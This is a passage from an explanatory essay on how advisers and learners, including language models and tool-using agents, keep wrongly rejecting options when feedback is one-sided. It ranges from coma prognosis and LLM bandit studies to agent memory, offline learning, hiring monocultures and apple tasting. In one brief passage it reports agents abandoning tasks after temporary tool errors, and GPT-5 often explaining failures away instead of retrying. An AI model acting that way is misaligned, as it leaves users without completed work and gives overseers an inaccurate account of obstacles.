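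Self-fulfilling mistakes therefore seem most likely when doctors act early or on weak evidence, and much less likely when several tests agree after two weeks. Doctors do sometimes act on weak evidence. In *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients*, doctors limited treatment early for about a third of the patients whose prognosis was still unclear.

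### What current guidance asks for

Clinical trials of treatments for cardiac arrest now often include safeguards against this problem. Under the protocol of one such trial, *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, doctors must wait for a formal assessment at 72 hours before they can withdraw life support on the basis of an expected poor outcome. The assessing doctor doesn't know which treatment the patient received and makes no recommendation about withdrawal. The wait prevents the earliest mistakes, but in the German study single bad signs were still misleading later in the first week.

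Guidance on AI models covers the problem less. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that US and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses mostly on predictive performance, which improved in the radiotherapy case. Balcarcel and colleagues add that TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction models, doesn't require developers to report how predictions might change treatment and so affect the model's later performance. *The PALLI-AI Framework*, a checklist for AI tools in end-of-life care, does address self-fulfilling predictions and describes them as largely absent from generic guidance.

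Many developers may not monitor their models at all. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review that found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release. To detect the harm in the radiotherapy case, such a plan would have to track who receives treatment and how many patients survive, as well as the accuracy of the predictions.

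## Language models that seldom return to a rejected option

Evidence that an AI adviser wrongly rejected an option can come from users who ignore the advice and try the option anyway, or from the adviser sometimes recommending it as a test. Users supply little of this evidence. If one user in a hundred ignores the advice and one in ten of those reports the result, the adviser gets one result for every thousand users it steers away. If the adviser also stops testing options it has rejected, it gets almost no evidence that could correct the error.

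Many advisers are now language models, which can learn from earlier results in the same conversation. An agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, can also save notes for later sessions, and developers can retrain a model on records of past use. A model may still keep rejecting an option by mistake after learning in any of these ways.

### Two planets and a hundred trials

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, gave DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 a bandit problem about a space explorer. In each trial the model chose Planet X or Planet Y and found either gold or nothing. It saw a list of its earlier choices and results but had to answer with a single letter, so it could not reason in writing first. In one version both planets had gold 25% of the time, and in the other X had gold 75% of the time and Y 25%. The researchers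 ran 200 games of 100 trials for each condition. The table gives the results at temperature 0, where a model's output is least random.

| | DeepSeek | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal planets: switched after finding nothing | 3% | 9% | 3% |
| Equal planets: games with at least 80% of choices on one planet | 97% | 90% | 95% |
| Unequal planets: switched after finding nothing | 2% | 10% | 1% |
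| Unequal planets: choices of the better planet | 95% | 96% | 98% |

In roughly two thirds of the games with DeepSeek or Gemini, and at least a third of those with GPT-4.1, the model chose only one planet after the opening trials. A person choosing by coin toss would switch after half of her failures and would almost never choose the same planet 80 times out of 100. Sticking to one planet lost nothing because the two were equal, but only trying both could have shown this.

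The models did well when the planets differed, finding gold in about 73 or 74 trials, compared with a best possible average of 75. But this test was easy because the better planet was X, which the models almost always tried first. If Y had been better, the same habits could have kept them away from it.

To describe this behaviour, Wang, Ward and Zhang fitted a learning rule that psychologists also use for people:

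$$V_{\text{new}} = V_{\text{old}} + A\,(r - V_{\text{old}}), \qquad P(X) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\tau\,(V_X - V_Y)}}$$

*V* is the learner's rating of a planet, and *r* is the latest result there. The learning rate *A* sets how far one result moves the rating, and τ sets how strongly the learner favours the higher-rated planet. When τ is zero she chooses at random, and as τ grows she approaches the greedy rule. When the planets were equal, the fitted learning rates averaged between 0.09 and 0.22, and the fitted τ was almost exactly 5, the highest value the researchers allowed. These values mean that the models updated their ratings slowly and chose almost deterministically.

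Both ratings start at 0. Suppose a find counts as 1, the learning rate is 0.2, and the learner finds gold on her first trip to X. Her rating of X rises to 0.2. Five empty trips lower it to about 0.07, but Y, which she has never visited, is still at 0. No result is worse than 0, so X will always be rated above an untried Y, and a learner who always picks the higher-rated planet will never visit Y.

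The rule probably doesn't fully explain why the models switched so rarely. With a lead of 0.2 and τ at 5, the learner would still choose Y 27% of the time, far more often than the models switched. Either the limit of 5 on τ was too low, or the models also tend to repeat their last choice, a tendency the rule doesn't include.

Raising the temperature made the output more random but did not produce useful exploration. At the highest setting, with equal planets, DeepSeek still chose the same planet again after about 85% of its failures. Gemini's behavior changed more. With unequal planets, it switched after 51% of its failures but also after 32% of its finds. It chose the better planet only 65% of the time and found gold in 50 trials instead of 74. About 2% of its answers were invalid and counted as failures, which accounts for little of the drop. Random switching, unlike useful exploration,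 does not favor options with little evidence or taper off as evidence comes in.

### How rigidity differs from the hot stove effect

In Denrell's account of the hot stove effect, learners drop an option that keeps giving bad results, but these models hardly ever left a planet after a bad result. A learner that rarely switches can therefore keep a first impression that was too favourable as well as one that was too harsh.

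In a July 2026 experiment reported in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues had GPT-5, GPT-4 and the small model Qwen2.5-7B each pass arithmetic questions to one of two other AI agents. One agent answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%. The model saw how often it had asked each agent and how often each had been right, and the prompt included a reminder that an agent with very few attempts might deserve more. Each model played 30 games of 50 questions, and in most games it still gave nearly all the questions to the same agent, sometimes the worse one. Qwen often stayed with one agent even when that agent was right only 10% of the time. GPT-5 explored more than the other two models but still often settled on one agent too early.

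Rigidity helps both kinds of error persist in the model, whether it wrongly favors an option or wrongly rejects one. When the model advises people, its users can restore the asymmetry between these errors, because they can see and correct mainly the cases where it wrongly favors an option.

### Reasoning, newer models and better prompts

Models differ in how readily they explore. In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several models with people who had played the same games. Without reasoning, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash explored too much, mostly at random. When models reasoned before each answer, they generally switched less at random and tried uncertain options more often. In a game with two options of fixed value, some models that reasoned behaved similarly to people. The reasoning model o3-mini, however, committed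 to an option too early.

In a harder game, the values of four options drifted over 300 rounds, so a low estimate of an option could become outdated. People did best in this game. Reasoning improved the models' results considerably, but even the reasoning models almost never deliberately tried options whose values were uncertain. As before, changing the temperature made no systematic difference.

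Reasoning seems to help models interpret evidence more than it helps them collect it. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (February 2026), Guiomar, Torre and colleagues measured the two skills separately in people and in models including GPT-5. One of four buttons showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%. Players tested buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then named the odd one out. Testing carried no penalty, so players had no reason to avoid a button for fear of a bad result. In eight models, more reasoning reduced the success lost to wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but reduced the success lost to poor choices of what to test by only 3.0. Some reasoning models drew conclusions at least as well as people, but every model was worse than people at choosing what to test, though for one model the difference could have been due to chance.

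Reading a record of past results correctly doesn't supply the results that are missing. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, a study they later extended to GPT-5.2, Harris and Slivkins (2025) showed models the past results of five options and asked for the one with the best average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 struggled, while GPT-5-mini was right every time. But a model that always picks the option with the best average is following the greedy rule, which can abandon a good option permanently.

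Giving a model explicit help with exploration can work better than leaving it to explore by itself. Choi and colleagues gave Qwen the formula for a standard exploration algorithm in a version of their game where the two agents were right 60% and 40% of the time. The share of games in which Qwen ended up favouring the worse agent fell from 50% to 23%, and to zero when a calculator computed the formula's scores. They ran this test only on Qwen, and a stronger model might need less help with the arithmetic.

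A model can also reject an option before it has seen any result. In *Semantic Bandits* (August 2026), Austin, Suleman and Cheung had three models choose among farm fields. When a field called "Arid Desert" yielded three times as much as one called "Productive Grassland", OLMo-3.1-32B hardly ever planted in the desert, and its loss was 97% of the maximum possible. Qwen3-32B's loss was 28% of the maximum. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's was 15%, the same as that of a standard algorithm that ignores names, but it lost much more because of a misleading name in a clothing task. With meaningless names, Qwen and Gemini explored about as much as the algorithm.

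The models also explored much more when every payoff was negative, even though the gaps between the options were the same. They seem to treat any positive payoff as good and stay with the option that produced it. An AI adviser may therefore be least likely to look for a better option when its first suggestion works tolerably well.

### Tools that start working

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, July 2026) is the closest test of whether a model will return to an option that has not worked. Agents had three groups of tools for the same scheduling tasks, and only one group worked at a time. The working group changed without warning, sometimes to one that had worked earlier and sometimes to one that had never worked. The table shows how often the agents did not use the working group at all in the turns after a change.

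| The group that now works | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | MiMo V2.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| had worked earlier | 0% | 25% | 0% | 17% |
| had never worked before | 13% | 34% | 39% | 57% |

All four models returned more readily to a group that had succeeded before than to one with no successes. The figures for groups with no successes combine those an agent had tried and seen fail with those it had never tried. GPT-5.5 did best partly because it seldom relied on a single group and often called several in the same turn. This helps an agent notice that a tool has recovered if extra calls use few resources, but a doctor can't give a patient three alternative treatments at once to see which one works.

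Ye then told the agents to reuse whatever had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. With this instruction, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek no longer left out a working group that was new to them. Gemini's rate of doing so fell only slightly, from 61% to 52%, and MiMo's rose from 34% to 44%. Even for the stronger models, the instruction helps only when the current choice fails, so it would not prompt an agent to return to a better tool while a mediocre one still works.

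### Saved notes about failures

An agent that keeps notes can carry a rejection from one session into the next. Suppose it needs to convert a file, but the conversion tool's server is down. The agent uses a slower method and writes in its notes that "the converter doesn't work." In later sessions it reads the note and uses the slower method again. The server may have been back within the hour, but the agent has no reason to check.

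If a tool works 95% of the time and 1,000 agents each try it once, about 50 will record a failure. If those 50 then avoid the tool because of their notes, none will discover the mistake. If the tool instead fails 95% of the time, about 50 will record a success, and all but two or three of them will discover their mistake the next time they use it.

Developers have good reasons to let agents save such notes. *CUA-Skill* (2026) describes a memory for computer-using agents that records failed skills and their contexts so that the agent doesn't keep choosing them. This saves time when a skill is unsuitable, but the agent may also treat a temporary fault as a lasting one. Some models already give up too easily within a single task. In tests, *ComplexMCP* (May 2026) found that models abandoned tasks after temporary tool errors. GPT-5 was especially prone to this and often explained the failure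 away instead of trying another approach.

Deleting a bad note may not be enough to get rid of the mistaken rule in it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how an agent that follows such a rule stores a record of its actions in memory and can later derive the same rule from that record. In the converter example, the agent's history would contain one failure of the tool and fifty successes of the slower method, so a new summary would probably recommend the slower method again, even if somebody had erased the original note. The paper reports associations between old and new rules that fit this account but don't prove it.

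Their remedy is to keep the raw records, write new guidance for each task and discard it afterwards. In October 2026 they tested this with Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma 4 31B on three sets of tasks. It had the highest success rate in seven of the nine combinations of model and task set. It would help less with the converter, because the raw records also contain no later attempts to use it.

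There is also evidence that notes about failures can make agents search more widely. In *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (November 2026), GPT-5.5 wrote itself lessons from its successes, its failures or both while working through a long series of tasks. It had to search for the tools it needed, and found 75.2% of them without notes, 78.7% with lessons from successes and 81.0% with lessons from failures. The lessons were advice on how to do better, such as searching separately for each part of a request, and the agent revised them as it worked. However, correct tool calls always succeeded, so the agent never saw a chance failure that could lead it to reject a good tool.

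How an agent records the cause of a failure therefore matters a great deal, because "the server timed out" gives it a reason to try again and "the converter doesn't work" does not. An agent that misses the cause can also make the opposite mistake and repeat an approach it should reject. In *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), agents retried puzzles with a record of their failed attempts, and 79% of the retries ended in exactly the same dead end. In their summaries, the agents blamed problems such as an unregistered click, when the plan itself could not succeed.

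Notes about successes can also go out of date. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested six models in November 2026 on tools that changed without warning. When the documentation didn't explain the change, agents with no experience of the tool succeeded 63% of the time, while agents whose experience predated the change succeeded only 23% of the time. The experienced agents repeated their old call without checking. Using a tool would ordinarily expose such an error, but these tools accepted the outdated call and reported no problem. An outdated success can therefore last when failures are silent, but an outdated rejection can last even when every failure would be obvious, because the agent never makes the call.

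None of these experiments tests the simplest case, in which an agent saves a note about a tool that failed once by chance and then has many opportunities to try it again. Researchers could test this by making a good tool fail on its first use for half of the agents, then counting how many of them ever use it again.

### Retraining on records with gaps

Developers can also retrain an adviser on a log of its recommendations and their outcomes. If users tried only what it recommended, the log contains no outcomes for the options it rejected. Developers who enter those missing outcomes as failures make the same mistake as the employer who counts every rejection as correct. If they leave the outcomes blank, the model has to estimate them from options that seem similar.

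Learning from a fixed log, or offline reinforcement learning, can also favor an option that looks good only because it was tried a few times and happened to work. Suppose a log covers repairs for one fault. The standard repair worked in 6,000 of 10,000 cases, or 60%. Another 20 repairs were tried only three times each, and each has a true success rate of 40%. There is a 73% chance that at least one of the 20 worked all three times. A learner that picks the repair with the highest average would then recommend that one to every customer, and the success rate would fall from 60% to 40%.

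In ordinary trial and error, the next few tries would expose the mistake. A learner with a fixed log can't make those tries before people use its advice, so many methods lower the scores of options that the log covers poorly. A simple version subtracts 1/√*n* from the average of an option with *n* tries. The standard repair then scores 0.60 − 0.01 = 0.59, and the option with three successes in three tries scores 1 − 0.58 = 0.42, so the learner keeps the standard repair.

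This rule comes with a guarantee. Suppose each option's true value lies within some margin of its estimate, and the learner picks the option with the highest score, meaning the estimate minus the margin. Then

$$\text{true value of the pick} \;\ge\; \text{its score} \;\ge\; \text{score of the best option} \;\ge\; \text{true value of the best option} - 2b$$

where *b* is the margin for the best option. The learner's loss is at most 2*b*, however badly the log covers everything else. Ying Jin, Zhuoran Yang and Zhaoran Wang proved a corresponding result for sequences of decisions in 2021. Conservative Q-learning, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, works in a similar spirit. During training, it lowers the estimated value of actions that the learner would favour but the log rarely contains.

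The guarantee is weak when the adviser has been rejecting the best option, because that option's margin is then very wide. Suppose a new repair works 75% of the time and has succeeded in three of its four tries. Its average is higher than the standard repair's, but its score is only 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. At the same success rate, it would need 40 tries to overtake the standard repair. If users follow the advice, next year's log will contain another 10,000 standard repairs and still only four of the new one. A lack of evidence is enough to keep the new repair rejected, even without an unlucky start.

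The caution is right when a bad choice could do serious harm and nobody can safely test the alternatives first. A system that learns drug doses from hospital records should not recommend a dose merely because three patients survived it. A gap in such records can also be informative, because doctors may have avoided the dose for good reasons they didn't write down. But if the gap exists because people followed the adviser's earlier advice, it reflects no independent judgement, and marking the option down again repeats the original rejection.

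The case for caution is also weaker when a failed trial does little harm and the developers will retrain the model on the result. A few failed repairs might each take an hour of a customer's time, while a better repair could help thousands of later customers. A wide margin is then a reason to try the option, and some exploration algorithms add the margin to the estimate instead of subtracting it.

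## What changes when many people share one adviser

Suppose ten companies each consider the same good software tool. If each judges it independently and has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance that all ten reject it is $0.3^{10}$, or about 6 in a million. If they all follow one adviser with the same error rate, the chance is 30%. In general, sharing an adviser raises the chance that all *n* learners reject a good option from $q^n$ to $q$, where *q* is the error rate of each learner and of the adviser.

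On average, three of the ten companies miss out on the tool at first, whether they judge it separately or share an adviser. But when they judge separately, at least one of them almost certainly starts using the tool and can tell the others that it works. If a shared adviser rejects it, none of them uses it, so no company can tell the others that it works.

### Partly shared mistakes

Most groups fall between these extremes. In the next table, some of the ten companies judge the tool for themselves and the rest follow the adviser. The adviser and the independent companies each have a 30% chance of rejecting it, and their mistakes are unrelated.

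| Companies that judge for themselves | Chance that all ten reject the tool |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 0.07% |
| 10 | 0.0006% |

Even two independent companies help a lot, but only if their mistakes are unrelated. Companies can make the same mistake without sharing an adviser. Suppose one good tool in ten has such an ugly website that 90% of companies reject it, while companies reject the other good tools 23% of the time. The average rejection rate is still 30%, but the chance that all ten companies reject a randomly chosen good tool is now 3.5%.

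The example also assumes that successes become known. A company that adopts the tool has to notice that it works, and the others have to hear about it, believe it and still be able to switch. Competitors may well keep a useful tool to themselves. If nobody shares results, an average of three companies in ten never benefit from the tool, whether or not they share an adviser.

The adviser may also be more accurate than the companies. Suppose there are 100 good tools, and the adviser wrongly rejects 10% of them while each company would wrongly reject 30% on its own. Ten companies would make 300 mistaken rejections if they judged separately and 100 if they followed the adviser. If they keep their results secret, they are better off with the adviser. If successes spread quickly, the separate companies soon correct almost all of their 300 mistakes, but the adviser's users keep missing ten good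 tools because none of them has tried those tools.

A shared adviser can make approach errors easier to discover. If it recommends a bad tool, all ten companies buy it and can compare results within weeks, so the mistake may be expensive but is unlikely to last.

### How other people bring an option back

A friend can correct someone's low opinion of a restaurant just by wanting to eat there. In an example reposted on MindBlog (2008), Alice dislikes a restaurant that Bob likes. Alone, she might never return, but she may go along when Bob wants to eat there, and could then change her mind. Bob doesn't have to persuade her, because he influences what she tries and she judges the food herself. Denrell and Gaël Le Mens modelled this kind of influence in 2007.

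Konovalova and Le Mens (2024), in *Opinion Homogenization and Polarization*, describe the model with two people and two options. When Alice chooses, the chance that she picks the restaurant is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_1 A + s_2 B)}}$$

where *A* is how much higher she rates it than the alternative, *B* is the same for Bob, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ set how strongly each opinion counts. Suppose both weights are 1 and Alice rates the restaurant 2 points below the alternative. If Bob has no preference, she goes there on 12% of her evenings out. If Bob rates it 2 points above the alternative, she goes on 50% of them. If he also rates it 2 points below, she goes on only 2%.

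Alice therefore tends to correct her underestimate when Bob likes the restaurant, but an underestimate they share tends to last. In simulations with two equally good options, the chance that the two people preferred the same one rose from 50% to 82% after 200 rounds. If people considered only their own opinions, they would still underestimate options, but their preferences would not converge.

The same thing can happen in a larger group. Denrell and Le Mens (2017) showed in *Information Sampling, Belief Synchronization, and Collective Illusions* that if most members come to dislike the best option by chance, few of them try it again, so the majority stays mistaken. This happens because people in their model are more likely to try what others like, even though none of them treats popularity as a sign of quality.

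When one group drops an option, another group may still be using it. Konovalova and Le Mens simulated two unconnected groups of five and found that, when each group reached a consensus, the two settled on different options about half the time. A visitor from one group could then tell the other something useful about the option it had dropped. If both groups asked the same adviser, they would be more likely to drop the same option, and a visitor would then have nothing new to report about it.

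Other people's results also help when successes are rare. If one new firm in ten succeeds, someone who knows five founders has a 59% chance of knowing no successful ones, while someone who knows thirty has a 4% chance. But if an adviser talks all of someone's friends out of starting firms, that person will see no successes among them, however many friends they have.

### Popularity and the options it crowds out

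People often use a popular option even though they don't like it. A doctor who has had bad luck with her hospital's standard treatment may have to keep prescribing it, so she has a chance to discover that it works. Le Mens, Denrell and colleagues (2019), in *Information sampling, judgment and the environment*, worked out that this extra exposure raises opinions when popularity mainly brings back people with a low opinion of the option, because their underestimates then get corrected. If popularity mainly brings back people who already like the option, it corrects their overestimates instead and can lower the average opinion.

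They derived a formula for the average estimate that learners eventually reach for each of two options. The next table applies it to options whose payoffs average 2 and 2.5, with a standard deviation of 2. Learners move their estimate halfway towards each new result. In the last row, the worse option's popularity makes the odds that a learner chooses it about seven times as high.

| | Worse option | Better option |
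|---|---|---|
| True value | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| Average estimate if both are equally popular | 1.17 | 2.00 |
| Average estimate if the worse option is more popular | 1.76 | 1.41 |

Popularity makes learners rate the worse option above the better one, even though they judge both only by their own results. The total underestimation is 1.33 points with or without this effect, but popularity shifts most of it to the less popular option. An adviser that sends most of its users to one option could similarly lead them to underestimate the alternatives.

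Le Mens and colleagues examined who returns to popular options by studying 455,903 members of a hotel chain's loyalty programme after their first stay. About 14% returned to the same hotel within 180 days. The researchers measured a hotel's popularity by its number of TripAdvisor reviews in the previous year. They estimated that 51 more reviews were associated with about 8% higher odds of returning among guests who had rated their first stay 1 out of 10, but about 3% lower odds among those who had rated it 10. These differences are small, but they fit the case in which popularity helps correct underestimation by bringing people back. The study does not show whether the guests who returned then changed their minds.

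### Ratings that everyone reads

On a review site, customers pool their experiences, which should make an unlucky first visit matter less. But they also use the pooled rating to decide where to go. Suppose two restaurants both deserve 4 stars, but one happens to start with three reviews averaging 5 stars and the other with three averaging 3. The first then attracts 97 more customers, whose reviews average 4, and ends up at 4.03. The second attracts only three more, also averaging 4, and ends up at 3.5. A restaurant that deserves only 3.7 stars but has plenty of reviews would rank above the second one.

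Le Mens, Kovács and colleagues (2018), in *How Endogenous Crowd Formation Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd*, analysed more than 80 million online ratings and found that items with higher averages attract more new ratings. In their simulations, this made average ratings too low, especially for items with few ratings, which therefore ranked lower than they should. They found the predicted pattern in an experiment and in large sets of real ratings. This is evidence that some good items are underrated, but it doesn't measure how many customers would have been happier with them.

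An AI adviser that simply recommended the highest-rated restaurants would pass these mistakes on to people who never look at the reviews. Those people wouldn't see that a 3.5 rating came from only six customers, and knowing that might have persuaded some of them to try the restaurant.

### When everyone gives up together

Sharing results early makes each person less likely to be wrong but can make the whole group more likely to abandon a good option. Suppose ten firms hire from a university whose graduates score 0.3 points above the alternative on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Each firm hires two graduates and drops the university if they do worse on average than the alternative. If each firm relies on its own two hires, it has a 34% chance of wrongly dropping the university, and the chance that all ten drop it is about 2 in 100,000. If the firms pool all twenty scores before deciding,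 each firm's chance of being wrong falls to 9%, but the chance that all ten drop the university rises to 9% because they all see the same average.

In the model by Banihashem and colleagues, people each make a few choices after seeing all earlier results. Sharing results this way can fail even though everyone has some reason to explore. Each of the two options has a fixed but unknown success rate. Everyone starts with the same prior beliefs, and each try takes a little effort, so people can skip a turn. Each person acts in her own interest, whether she wants as many successes as possible or just one, as when someone asks an AI system for several drafts and keeps the best.

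A simplified example shows how the group gets stuck. Suppose everyone knows that a familiar method works 52% of the time but knows nothing about a new method, so they consider every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely for it. Each person has two tasks. The first person tries the new method on her first task, because a success would raise its expected success rate to 67% and she could use it again on her second.

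If the new method fails on the first try, its expected success rate falls to 33%. Even a success on the next person's first task would raise it only to 50%, still below the familiar method's 52%. Trying the new method can't improve her second choice, so neither she nor anyone after her tries it. If the new method really works 80% of the time, the group has a one-in-five chance of abandoning it after a single try. Someone with a hundred tasks of her own would try again because she would have time to benefit from what she learned, but when fifty people have two tasks each, none of them has enough reason to.

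In the model, both success rates are unknown. The proof requires that trying an option takes little enough effort, and it concerns the option that initially looked worse. For example, if people initially expect that option to succeed one time in three and each person makes three choices, the group may abandon it after five or fewer tries, even if it is clearly better.

Computer scientists measure the resulting loss as regret, the total amount by which the group falls short of what it could expect if everyone knew the success rates from the start. Banihashem and colleagues proved that the average regret after *T* people is at least

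$$c\,(T-N)$$

where *c* and *N* are positive numbers that depend on the problem but not on *T*. In the long run, a hundred times as many people therefore lose about a hundred times as much. With a good exploring algorithm, regret grows roughly with the square root of *T* at worst, so a hundred times as many people lose only about ten times as much.

We can't tell from the theorem how often groups get stuck in practice. The researchers proved only a minimum chance of getting stuck, which shrinks quickly as each person makes more choices, and they don't know how fast the real chance falls. They also assume that everyone sees the full record, and what happens when people see only part of it is an open question. Some groups do succeed. For example, if results never vary and each person needs only the better of two results, the first person tries both options and everyone else can see which is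 better.

### When differences between people do the exploring

People who want different things try different options, which can produce useful evidence even if nobody means to explore. Suppose an adviser recommends fertilisers to farmers. Fertiliser A adds 2 units of yield for each point of soil acidity, but the adviser believes it adds only 1.5. Fertiliser B adds 4 units on any soil. A is better wherever acidity is above 2, but the adviser recommends it only above 2.67.

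Farmers with very acidic soil still get A, and their harvests show that A adds 2 units per point of acidity. The adviser corrects its estimate and starts recommending A to farmers with an acidity between 2 and 2.67. If every farm had an acidity between 1 and 2.5, no farmer would get A, and the adviser would keep its mistaken estimate.

Banihashem and colleagues cite several proofs of this kind. The greedy rule can perform almost as well as possible if the people who arrive differ enough from one another and the value of each option depends linearly on their characteristics. It can also do well when a great many options are nearly as good as the best, because a learner who wrongly drops one still has plenty of others.

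These results hold only if the adviser takes users' differences into account and can learn about some users from the results of others. An adviser that gives everyone the same answer gets no such benefit. If the adviser could learn nothing about A's effect on milder soil from its effect on very acidic soil, results from the farmers with very acidic soil could not correct the adviser's mistake about the other farmers.

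### How often AI models make the same mistake

People who use different AI models may still get the same wrong advice. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers that models gave to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. In another set, of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

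Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Some of the agreement could be because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, in which case people who had never consulted one another might choose them too. The tests predate the current models and used exam questions with known answers rather than options that somebody could try.

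*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* found even closer agreement in October 2026. When models got the benchmark's questions wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so in about nine out of ten cases where the majority was wrong, some model had given the right answer.

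A minority answer is more useful when people can test it. If 14 models recommend one repair and the fifteenth recommends another, a mechanic can try both on similar machines and see which works. Only one model has to suggest the good repair, as long as she is willing to try it. If she follows the majority, she won't find out whether the other repair works.

Different language models also tend to suggest similar ideas. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that on creative tasks, different models' responses resemble one another much more than different people's do. This could narrow what researchers or firms try, since teams that ask different models for ideas may get much the same list. But the finding only concerns what models suggest. To show that good ideas are being lost, researchers would have to track which suggestions teams pursued and test some of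 those they passed over.

### Applicants whom every employer rejects

In hiring, researchers can count how many applicants get no interview anywhere. Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate 60 résumés for 30 jobs, then simulated employers who each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview. The figure would have been 0.3% if the employers had ranked applicants at random, and 75% if they had all used the same model. The 20 employers excluded about as many people as five or six employers choosing independently would have.

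Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, and ranking people at random is a poor way to hire. So the researchers also rated some of the applicants themselves and simulated a market in which each employer had one job to fill. When all employers used the same randomly chosen model, the best applicants were less likely to get a job than when employers used different models. This comes closer to showing that good options are lost, although it relies on the researchers' opinions of résumés rather than on job performance.

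Accuracy mattered as well as variety. Employers as a group did best when each used a recent model from a different company. Those models were more accurate than randomly chosen ones, though their mistakes were more alike.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by a company called pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and pymetrics assessed the results with algorithms trained on how current employees had played. Many jobs shared an algorithm with others. The algorithms recommended 58% of applicants for the average job, and employers usually rejected the rest without further review.

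Ten percent of the people who applied for four jobs got no recommendation. If the four decisions had been independent, with the average rejection rate, the figure would have been about 3%. Four percent of those who applied for ten jobs got none, which is also more than independent decisions would produce. One reason is that pymetrics kept each applicant's game results for 330 days, so a single bad session could count against her many times. In an earlier experiment, other researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants whom every company rejected was close to what independent decisions would produce.

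Bommasani and colleagues also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's algorithms. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them, but applicants don't apply everywhere. If they chose among jobs that had attracted similar people, they would need 25 applications to bring the chance of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. The study shows that the same people faced repeated rejection, but it didn't measure how well they would have done the work, so it can't show how many good employees the employers missed.

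Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that a shared algorithm need not leave more people without work. If 90 employers each hire one of 100 applicants, ten people are left without a job whether or not the employers share an algorithm. An applicant whom the shared algorithm wrongly ranks sixtieth still gets a job, because the first 59 employers hire the people ranked above her and the next employer hires her. With separate algorithms, she could be every employer's second choice and still not get a job.

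They are more persuaded by the objection that a shared algorithm learns less, because it tends to favour familiar kinds of candidates over those employers know little about. They suggest that one system built from many different algorithms could do at least as well as using the algorithms separately, but doubt that anyone could build it in practice.

The argument about jobs also depends on employers having a fixed number of places to fill. Choices about drugs, repairs and research ideas don't usually have that limit. If every hospital follows the same bad advice to avoid a drug, the alternatives don't run out, so no hospital has to try it.

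## How to re-test rejected options and what it costs

Under one-sided feedback, a learner can find her avoidance errors only by trying options she thinks are bad. If her judgement is any good, most of these trials will disappoint her. She therefore has to decide how often to re-test, which options to try, and who will bear the failures.

### The apple taster

Mathematicians study the first of these choices with a problem called apple tasting. A sorter looks at apples one at a time and either tastes or throws away each one. Tasting a rotten apple is an approach error, and throwing away a good one is an avoidance error. She learns whether an apple was good only if she tastes it.

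David Helmbold, Nicholas Littlestone and Philip Long, who introduced the problem in 1992, compared her with a sorter who learns the truth about every apple, including those he throws away. Suppose that an apple's looks determine its quality, and that the fully informed sorter makes at most *M*₊ approach errors and *M*₋ avoidance errors, however many apples he sees. Over *T* apples, a sorter who learns only from tasting can then keep her expected number of mistakes to at most

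$$M_+ + 2\sqrt{T\,M_-}$$

With 10,000 apples and *M*₊ = *M*₋ = 5, the fully informed sorter makes at most 10 mistakes. The limit for the taster is 5 + 2√50,000, or about 452.

*Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the proof, which shows where the extra mistakes come from. The taster uses the same rule as the fully informed sorter, but when the rule rejects an apple, she tastes it anyway with probability √(*M*₋/*T*), which here is about one rejected apple in 45. Over 10,000 apples she re-tests up to 222 rejects, and nearly all of them may be rotten. Re-testing also takes time to expose an error. When her rule wrongly rejects good apples, she throws away an average of 44 of them before she happens to taste one and corrects the rule. She may have to make five such corrections, for a total of 220 lost apples.

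She can't reduce both losses at once. The next table gives the limits for other re-testing rates. It excludes the five approach errors that the fully informed sorter could also make.

| Share of rejects she re-tests | Rotten apples tasted in re-tests | Good apples lost before she corrects her rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 4,995 | 5,005 |
| 1 in 200 | 50 | 995 | 1,045 |
| 1 in 45 | 222 | 220 | 442 |
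| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 45 | 1,045 |

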